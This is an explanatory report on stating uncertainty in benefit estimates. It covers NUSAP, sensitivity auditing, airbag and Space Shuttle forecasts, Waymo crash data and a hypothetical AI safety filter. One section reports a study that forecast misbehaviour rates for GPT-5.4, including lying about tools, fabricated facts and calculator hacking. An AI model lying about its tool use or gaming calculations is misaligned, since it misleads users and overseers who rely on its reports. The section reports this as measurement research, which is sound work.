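Some authors leave out uncertainty on purpose. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) write that advisers give overconfident advice partly because they are overconfident, but that they may also do it knowingly, because they expect to lose influence if they express uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on how much stating a number's uncertainty lowers trust in it. The experiments involved 5,780 people in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of the uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure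 could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges lowered trust little or not at all.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes another set of experiments by Gaertig and Simmons that supports the same conclusion. People predicting the results of baseball games were more likely to prefer an adviser who gave uncertain advice, such as a percentage probability.

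This is somewhat reassuring for authors who want to report a range, but the ranges in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments were fairly narrow. The top of the filter's range is about 2,400 times the bottom, so readers may reasonably trust the analyst but conclude that they can't learn much from the estimate.

### A remedy for each step

| How the value hardens | Remedy | For the filter |
|---|---|---|
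| The author gives too many digits | Round to what the evidence allows | "Between about 0.1 and 200", not "4.00" |
| The caveat moves to an appendix | Put the kind and source of each input beside its value | "10 per million (assumed, no data)" |
| Someone quotes the result alone | Lead with the range or break-even value | "Worth its cost if at least 2.5 requests per million would cause harm" |
| Another model takes the result as an input | Keep the label attached to the number | A spreadsheet column called "benefit_assumed" |
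| A complex model lends authority to its inputs | Have someone examine the inputs and the purpose of the model | NUSAP and sensitivity auditing, explained below |

Rounding should come at the end, since rounding at every stage of a calculation adds errors. The right number of digits depends on the uncertainty. The 6.7% false-alarm rate in *CT0*, for example, has a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%, so reporting it as "about 7%" loses nothing useful. An author can still publish the unrounded values in a data file for people who want to repeat the calculation.

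Rounding can help readers remember a figure more accurately. *Psychological AI* describes an experiment in which people read news articles with either exact or rounded numbers, such as 28,752 or 30,000 transfer students. Those who read the rounded version later recalled figures closer to the exact number, although they had never seen it.

If a report leads with a range, people can quote only the end they like. For example, they can turn "between 0.1 and 200" into "up to $200 of benefit per dollar". Leading with a break-even value avoids this problem because it is a single number.

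*Keeping the label attached* means putting it where it will be copied with the number. A footnote gets left behind when someone copies a cell or takes a screenshot of a chart. A word in the column heading, the chart itself or a variable name in the code is more likely to survive. A second team that reuses the number should trace it to the original source and copy the label from there, because the label may already be missing from the slide where they found the number.

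### NUSAP

In their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that keeps a number together with information about its quality. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from laboratory reports, such as 20 ± 1 grams. Assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the number is. Pedigree describes how it was produced, usually as scores from 0 to 4 on several criteria.

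Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2005), for example, scored empirical basis by giving a 4 for large samples of direct measurements, a 1 for an educated guess and a 0 for crude speculation. They also scored how closely the quantity measured resembles the quantity of interest. An analyst might describe the filter's assumed p and the measured catch rate of the classifier in *CT0* as follows.

| | Harmful requests (p) | Catch rate in *CT0* |
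|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 10 | 89 |
| Unit | Per million requests | % of harmful test requests |
| Spread | A factor of 10 either way | ± 1.4 percentage points |
| Assessment | Low confidence, since the spread is a guess too | Good for this test set, uncertain for real users |
| Pedigree: empirical basis | 0 | 4 |
| Pedigree: closeness to the quantity of interest | 4 | 2 |

The last two rows separate problems that a range alone would combine. The company has defined exactly the p it needs but has no data on it. The catch rate comes from 2,000 test requests, which may differ from those that real attackers send.

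Analysts can also plot each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. The most worrying inputs have a strong influence and a weak pedigree, as both p and H do in the filter estimate.

The scores are judgements, and two analysts may well disagree about whether the catch rate should get a 2 or a 3 in the last row. Averaging the scores into a single pedigree of 2.4, for example, would be another case of false precision. They are more useful as a list of weaknesses, with a sentence explaining each.

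### Sensitivity auditing

A notation that describes each input may not reveal a problem with the whole model. In *What do I make of your latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) proposed sensitivity auditing for models that inform policy. An audit examines the inputs, but also who built the model, for what purpose, and what they left out.

They give seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using the model as rhetoric, for example to make a decision already taken look scientific.
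2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainties that the author has shrunk to get a clear result, or inflated to avoid one.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before publication, because critics will find them afterwards.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to examine.
6. Do the right sums, which is more important than doing the sums right.
7. Explore the assumptions together, not one at a time.

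Applying the sixth rule would have exposed the misuse of the 94% figure. NHTSA calculated it correctly, but it is the share of crashes in which the last failure was the driver's, which is the wrong quantity for estimating how many crashes automated cars would prevent. The second rule applies to the filter, because its formula depends on the unstated assumption that blocked users don't get the same answer elsewhere.

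An audit has no pass mark, and its quality depends on the auditor's independence. A company that audits its own filter has an incentive to stop at the fifth rule. Outsiders can do much of the audit if the company publishes the formula and inputs, which fit on half a page for a model with five inputs.

### What official guidance asks for

US federal agencies must follow Circular A-4 when they analyse major regulations. The White House budget office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025 an executive order directed the office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text, so the 2023 version is now withdrawn guidance. The 2003 text also contains the warning against judging net benefits by a benefit-cost ratio, which was discussed earlier in connection with a draft of the 2023 version.

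The 2003 circular covers several of the remedies above. It explains that an estimate of $220 million implies a precision of plus or minus $5 million, while $222 million implies plus or minus half a million. It asks agencies to state the assumptions that strongly affect estimated benefits and to test plausible alternatives. If an agency can't put a value on a benefit, the circular recommends a break-even calculation. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, agencies must provide a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty.

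The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, goes further in requiring every scientific assessment to address uncertainty, whatever the sums at stake. Under its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, assessors identify the sources of uncertainty and then state their combined effect on the conclusion, using probabilities or ranges as far as possible. If they can't quantify a source, they describe it separately and state that the conclusion is conditional on their assumptions about it.

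EFSA also gives its assessors a scale that ties words to numbers. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 90%, and "very likely" means 90% to 95%. This prevents a common misreading, in which one person writes "likely" to mean slightly more than even odds and the next reads it as near certainty. The scale doesn't help with a quantity like p, for which the assessor has no basis for a probability. In that case, the assessor can honestly report only what follows if p has a given value.

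### The filter, reported badly and well

Here is a sentence that the filter company might put in a press release:

> Our analysis shows that the filter returns $4.00 of safety per dollar.

The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the wording is misleading. "Shows" and "returns" suggest that someone observed the benefit. The two decimal places imply that the figure is accurate to within half a cent. "Safety" is the company's guess at the harm from a bad answer, multiplied by its guess at how often such answers would occur. "Per dollar" suggests that the estimate counts the full cost, but it leaves out the cost of building and running the filter. Writing "an estimated $4.00" would not help much, since almost every figure in a press release is an estimate.

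A sound version takes a paragraph and a table:

> Nobody has measured how much harm this filter prevents. With the illustrative values below, it is worth its cost if at least 2.5 requests per million would lead to harm when answered. The company assumed 10 per million and has no data on the true rate. Over the ranges in the table, the benefit could be from about 0.1 to 200 times the cost, and the filter has roughly a 30% chance of costing more than it saves. The result depends mostly on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each one does. The estimate leaves out the cost of building and running the filter and assumes that blocked users do not get the same answer elsewhere.

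| Input | Value | 90% range | Kind | Evidence that should replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that would lead to harm (p) | 10 per million | 1 to 100 | Assumed | Reviewed samples of real requests, with follow-up |
| Share of those that the filter stops (e) | 80% | Held fixed | Assumed | A test on harmful requests |
| Harm from one such answer (H) | $10,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 | Assumed | Records of losses |
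| Harmless requests blocked (f) | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | Assumed | A test on a sample of ordinary requests |
| Cost of one wrong block (v) | $2 | $0.50 to $8 | Assumed | A pilot that follows up blocked users |

All five inputs are assumed, including the two that the company could measure. Once the company has tested the filter, the entries for e and f should change to "measured", with the sample size and error. The ranges are assumed too, which is why the paragraph rounds the chance of a loss to 30%. It omits the ratio of 4, but readers can calculate that from the table, where they will see what it depends on.

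Few people will put that paragraph on a slide, so the company should also write the short version itself: "Based on assumed values, this is worth its cost if at least 2.5 requests per million would cause harm. Nobody has measured that rate." If someone cuts the second sentence, the first still contains the condition.

### When readers ignore caveats or authors hide behind them

A sceptic could argue that none of these practices work, since Singh's warning was in the main text of a short brief and his own agency still dropped it. The experiments on precision and trust measured only how people react to a number they have just read. They didn't track what happens when people pass the number on, so it remains unclear how often they repeat the label with it.

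The 94% case suggests that a caveat is weakest when it is in a separate sentence from the number, because people can quote "94%" and leave out the warning. A break-even value is harder to quote without its condition, since the condition makes up most of the sentence. This is a reason to include the uncertainty in the claim itself, although people can still misquote it deliberately.

The other complaint is that caveats protect authors more than they inform readers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* partly supports this. Of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed, 198 acknowledge uncertainty, typically through disclaimers, but only 72 specify which risks they leave out. The benchmarks address uncertainty about how a test score relates to risk in real use only through statements about scope. A disclaimer like "results may not generalise" is safe to write because no later finding could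 prove it wrong.

A useful caveat makes a claim that could turn out to be wrong, and it should affect what the author recommends. One example is "The filter is not worth its cost if fewer than 2.5 requests per million would cause harm." An analyst who calls her inputs illustrative and then recommends the filter because the ratio is 4 does not meet this standard, since she uses the ratio as evidence while relying on the label to deflect criticism. If she has no evidence for p, she has to base her recommendation on something else, such as the company's willingness to pay $2,500 for each harmful answer it prevents.

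Authors can also correct people who drop the label. In January 2022, almost seven years after Singh's brief, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure. The department could have corrected its own documents at any time.

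## What happened when real data arrived

The 94% figure spread before anyone had enough crash records from automated cars to test it. Researchers have checked some other estimates against later records, but Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) note in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* that this rarely happens once a regulation is in force. They made this comparison for airbags.

### Airbags and seat belts

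In July 1984 the US government ordered carmakers to install protection that works automatically, such as airbags or self-fastening seat belts. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) forecast that front airbags in every passenger car would save between 4,570 and 9,110 lives a year if 12.5% of people also wore lap and shoulder belts.

By late 1996 carmakers had built about 56 million vehicles with airbags. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* then estimated that a fleet fully equipped with airbags would save slightly more than 3,000 lives a year. This figure includes light trucks, which the forecast left out, so the gap between the two figures would probably be wider without them.

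Little crash data was available for the forecast. General Motors had stopped selling airbags in 1976. Ford and General Motors had then agreed to build 440,000 cars with airbags as a demonstration, which would have supplied crash data, but the plan collapsed in 1977 when a new transportation secretary chose to require automatic protection instead. NHTSA reviewed the accident data it had and concluded that an airbag alone would cut an occupant's risk of death by 20% to 40%.

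For *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (1996), Kahane used records of 7,933 drivers who died in cars with airbags. Millions of cars had an airbag for the driver but none for the front passenger, so he compared the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths in those cars with the ratio in similar cars that had two airbags or none. He also compared frontal crashes, where airbags mainly help, with other crashes, and averaged the two results. Airbags reduced driver deaths by 11% (confidence bounds 7% to 15%). The reduction was 13% for unbelted drivers and 9% for belted drivers.

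The forecast was about right for people who wore belts. Its midpoints were a 45% reduction in deaths for a lap and shoulder belt and 50% for a belt plus an airbag. If 100 unprotected people would have died, 55 would die with belts and 50 with both, so the airbag prevents 9% of the remaining deaths, the same figure Kahane found. For people without belts, whom the rule was especially meant to protect, the forecast's midpoint was a 30% reduction and the later figure was 13%.

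The other large error was in the assumed rate of belt use. The 12.5% was reasonable for 1984, but by 1996 about 68% of people wore belts. An airbag saves fewer lives when belts already prevent many of the deaths. A rough calculation, starting from 1,000 people who would die without belts or airbags, shows how much each error matters. It assumes that belts prevent 45% of deaths and that airbags prevent 9% of the remaining deaths among people wearing belts.

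| Belt use | Effect of an airbag without a belt | Lives airbags save |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (1984 assumption) | 30% (1984 midpoint) | 269 |
| 12.5% | 13% (later estimate) | 120 |
| 68% (1996) | 13% | 75 |

The calculation also assumes that people with and without belts have equally severe crashes. It puts the unbelted share of people saved by airbags at 55%, compared with 72% in NHTSA's 1996 projection, so it probably exaggerates the effect of belt use.

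The 12.5% figure for belt use was measured, but it became an assumption when NHTSA applied it to a future fleet. The rule then helped to make that assumption wrong. The rule would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population had required people to wear belts, and Kahane credits it with breaking the deadlock over such laws. Belt use tripled between 1984 and 1987. NHTSA had considered that laws could raise belt use, and the same analysis estimates that they would save 5,920 to 7,510 lives a year if 70% of people complied. But its summary presents the laws as an alternative to airbags, and its airbag figures assume belt use of 14% or less.

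The benefit tables in the 1984 summary also have no entry for people killed by airbags. By November 1996 NHTSA had identified 52 such deaths, 32 of them children, and estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives. It projected that airbags would kill 128 children a year once every vehicle had them if nothing changed, and it proposed allowing airbags that inflate with less force.

Thompson and colleagues swapped inputs between models to separate errors in the inputs from changes in the model. The 1984 model became invalid when they gave it 1997 values, so they put the 1984 values into a cost-effectiveness model published in 1997. Airbags looked more cost-effective with the 1984 values than with the real data. The three most important errors were in the estimates of airbag effectiveness, the number of deaths and injuries without airbags, and belt use, and all three made airbags look better.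 Thompson and colleagues still concluded that airbags are a reasonable investment, so a badly wrong estimate can lead to a defensible decision.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a much wider gap when he helped investigate the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to the official Rogers report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

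The higher estimates had some data behind them. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, because new rockets have faults that engineers later fix. He thought special care with parts and inspection might achieve 1 in 100. These figures are transferred values with their adjustments stated. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no people and that a vehicle with a crew must have a probability of success very close to 1, but they were treating a requirement for the Shuttle as evidence of its reliability.

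NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. This is about 1 loss in 68 flights, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

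The engineers' figure fits the whole record well, but it was probably too low for the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at each stage. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It fell mostly in steps after the two accidents, when NASA fixed faults it had not recognised or had not taken seriously enough.

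The reconstruction is itself a model, and hindsight may have made the early faults look more dangerous than they were. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all returning safely. But those 24 successes didn't rule out a risk that high. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, they showed only that the risk was below about 12%, so they gave almost no support to a claim of 1 in 100,000.

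### Automated cars

Early estimates for automated cars ranged from the 34% of crashes that better sensing might prevent to the misread 94%. Later evidence comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the service's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with those of human drivers.

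The baseline was human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. This avoids the objection to comparing a million miles in dry suburbs with a national average. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with a reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

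| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| With an inflated airbag | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found no significant increase in any of them.

The 96% is a difference in rates for one type of crash, in a few cities, for one company's cars. It doesn't prove that the old 94% was right, because the 94% never measured how many crashes automated cars would prevent. The 34% is a poor forecast of these results, which supports the industry's objection that designers would also keep the cars from making human planning mistakes.

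The study can't show whether the cars reduce deaths. At the national rate quoted earlier, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and have a 54% chance of none. The national rate includes fast rural roads, so the rate for city streets may be lower, which would make the test even weaker. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since January 2025, but showing that a death rate is no worse than the human rate takes 275 million miles even if nobody dies.

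An author could estimate deaths by assuming that they fall in the same proportion as injuries. This is plausible because serious crashes also fell, but it is still an assumption. The study also comes from Waymo, whose cars it assesses. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA. Both are public, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with a different baseline.

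### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The GPT-5.4 forecasts described near the start of this report are a rare case in which an AI company published its predictions and then checked them. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's June 2026 summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would be a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as large.

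Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After its release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are these later ones. The researchers later corrected two mistakes. One was entering 74 instead of 267.7 as the previous model's rate of fabricated facts, which made the simulation look better than it was.

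In the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 12 times (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 7 times (54%). The cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremist content. No model had failed on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is fair if the question is which method gives more warning. Without those three cases, the hard prompts score 7 out of 10 and the other method scores 9, a much smaller difference.

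The more demanding comparison is with assuming that nothing will change. Here are four of the 20 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

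The simulation predicted the first two changes very well, but for the last two, copying the old rate would have been more accurate. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was closer than the old rate on 11, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, where it gave the closer forecast for 8 of 11 behaviours. Many rates barely changed between models, and in those cases the old rate is hard to beat. An author who has an earlier measurement should use it as the baseline that a more elaborate method has to beat.

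To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had had with it, and compared its simulated behaviour with its real behaviour. Since the users' requests were the same, any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy, but nobody has yet shown forecasts that accurate for a new release.

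The method needs conversations from an earlier deployment, so it can't help with the first product of its kind. Williams and colleagues tested one substitute, 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. Old conversations are also a poor guide if a new ability changes what people ask for. For example, they won't include requests to run a laboratory robot if users knew the assistant couldn't do it.

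The method also cannot reliably measure harms that are rare and severe. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For the invented filter, the simulation might detect the assumed p of 1 in 100,000, but the break-even value of 1 in 400,000 is below OpenAI's limit. The company therefore couldn't tell from a simulation that found nothing whether the filter was worth its cost.

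Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and found none. This negative result also depends on the assumptions that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search never missed one that appeared ten or more times in about 700,000 replies. The search would have found calculator hacking, the one new kind they know of in the earlier releases, which is some evidence that it works. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weaker evidence that the search would find rare kinds.

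### Updating the filter

Suppose the company runs a pilot of two million requests with the filter switched off and finds that six led to harm. That is 3 per million, well below the assumed 10. With so few events, it is better to combine the observed rate with the assumed one and keep track of the uncertainty than to replace the assumed rate.

Bayes' theorem does this by updating a prior with the data. For a rate of rare events, a convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. Its mean is the best guess, and its shape controls how sure the company is, with a smaller shape meaning less sure. The company has no data, so it chooses a mean of 10 per million and a shape of only 0.5. If the events are independent, the new mean is

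(shape + events) / (shape / old mean + requests) = (0.5 + 6) / (0.5 / 10 + 2) = 6.5 / 2.05 ≈ 3.2 per million

with requests counted in millions. The formula treats the assumed value as if it were half a harmful request in 50,000. The pilot is 40 times as large, so it almost entirely decides the answer. Williams and colleagues do something similar when they add half an event to each count, so that a behaviour they never saw doesn't get a rate of exactly zero.

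| | Before the pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p, per million | 10 | 3.2 |
| 90% range of p | 0.04 to 38 | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| R at the mean of p | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% range of R | 0.02 to 15 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Chance that R is below 1 | 38% | 33% |

R falls from 4 to about 1.3, and its range still includes the break-even value of 1. (The table holds the other four inputs at their central values. The prior also allows for much rarer harm than the range of 1 to 100 per million used earlier.)

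The last row shows that the chance that the filter isn't worth its cost went down slightly, even though the central estimate fell by two thirds. Before the pilot, harmful requests might have been almost nonexistent. The six cases rule that out, but they also rule out very high rates, so both the best and the worst outcomes the company had considered possible are gone. If the company kept finding 3.2 harmful requests per million, it would need about 16 million requests before the lower end of the range for p rose above 2.5.

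A different starting guess would have made little difference. With the same shape, a starting guess of 100 per million would also end at about 3.2, and a guess of 1 would end at 2.6. A larger shape would matter more. With a shape of 20, as if the company had already seen 20 harmful requests, the new mean would be 6.5 per million and R would be 2.6. A company that had only guessed at p could not justify such a prior. If the author states the shape, readers can see whether a guess has been given that much weight.

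The pilot also provided no data on the other inputs. With the earlier ranges for H, f and v, the 90% range for R is still about 0.05 to 30, and the chance of a loss rises from 28% to about 46%. The expected net benefit drops from $522,000 to about $21,000 per million requests. A company that goes by expected value would still install the filter, but it now has a stronger reason to study the harm from each answer.

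### When deployment data mislead

The pilot worked because the filter was off. Suppose the company had switched the filter on and then found six harmful answers in two million requests. The filter stops 80% of harmful requests, so the company would see only a fifth of them, and the two million requests would be worth only 400,000 for estimating p. The new mean would be

(0.5 + 6) / (0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 14 per million

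and R would be about 5.8. An analyst who forgot the filter would report 3.2 per million and might recommend removing a safeguard that was working well. The better a safeguard works, the less harm remains to show that anyone needs it. The correction depends on e, which may itself be no more than an assumed value.

Airbag statistics depend on a correction of the same kind, because nobody can identify the people an airbag saved. Glassbrenner (2003) explains that NHTSA doesn't examine crashes one by one to find them. It calculates lives saved from the number of people who died, the protection they had and the effectiveness of that protection. If airbags prevent a share e of deaths, the deaths that still occur are the remaining 1 − e, so

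lives saved = deaths × e / (1 − e)

For Kahane's 7,933 drivers and his 11%, this calculation gives about 980 lives saved, with a range of about 600 to 1,400 across his confidence bounds. The review *Motor Vehicle Safety* repeats an NHTSA estimate that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives as of 2017. Despite the precision of that figure, the true number could be anywhere from about 31,000 to 72,000 if the effect were as uncertain as it was in 1996.

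Differences in reporting can change a measured rate without any change in safety. If only half of the people harmed in the pilot told the company, the true number was 12, and R would be about 2.4 instead of 1.3. Comparisons can be especially misleading when the two sides report differently. Drivers often don't tell the police about small collisions, while a company with automated cars may have to report them all. Its cars would then seem to crash more often even if they drove just as well. Counting only crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed reduces this problem, because people are more likely to report those.

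Exposure changes too. Kahane found in later work that the percentage effectiveness of airbags had stayed quite stable, while the number of lives saved each year changed with the number of vehicles that had airbags and the miles people drove. An author who reuses an earlier result should therefore keep the percentage and look up current figures for equipped vehicles and miles driven.

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical language model misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast can therefore seem accurate or inaccurate depending on which weeks it is compared with. The researchers chose their comparison period in advance, from the 7th to the 21st day after release.

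The rates later measured in real conversations only approximate how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved, because another model labelled the replies. That model used the same instructions for the simulated and real conversations, which makes the comparison fair. But if it misses half of all lies in both sets, the forecast can match the outcome while both are too low. The real conversations did not include business customers, software that calls the model directly, or chats with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

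### Which estimates get checked

The errors in these four cases may not be typical, because people don't choose at random which estimates to check. Feynman examined the Shuttle figures because a Shuttle had been lost. Airbags were controversial, and the US keeps a record of every fatal crash. If nobody argues about a safeguard and nobody counts the harm it is meant to prevent, the estimate of its benefit will probably never be checked. Companies can also choose which checks to publish.

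Selection can make estimates look biased even when they are too high as often as too low. Suppose a company considers 100 safeguards that all have a true ratio of 2. It estimates half of them at 4 and half at 1, and installs only those with an estimate above 3. When the data arrive, they show that the company overestimated every installed safeguard by a factor of two. The 50 it rejected never produce any data, so nobody learns that those estimates were too low.

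Selection may explain part of the optimism in the airbag forecast, since a regulator is more likely to require a device with high estimated benefits. It explains little of the Shuttle managers' optimism, because no plausible amount of selection could make a failure rate of 1 in 68 look like 1 in 100,000.

A company can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which estimates it will check, when, and against what figure. Williams and colleagues did this by registering their forecasts, so readers know about the 21-fold miss as well as the successes. Rejected safeguards are harder to check, because someone has to install a few of them on a small scale to find out whether they would have been worth having.
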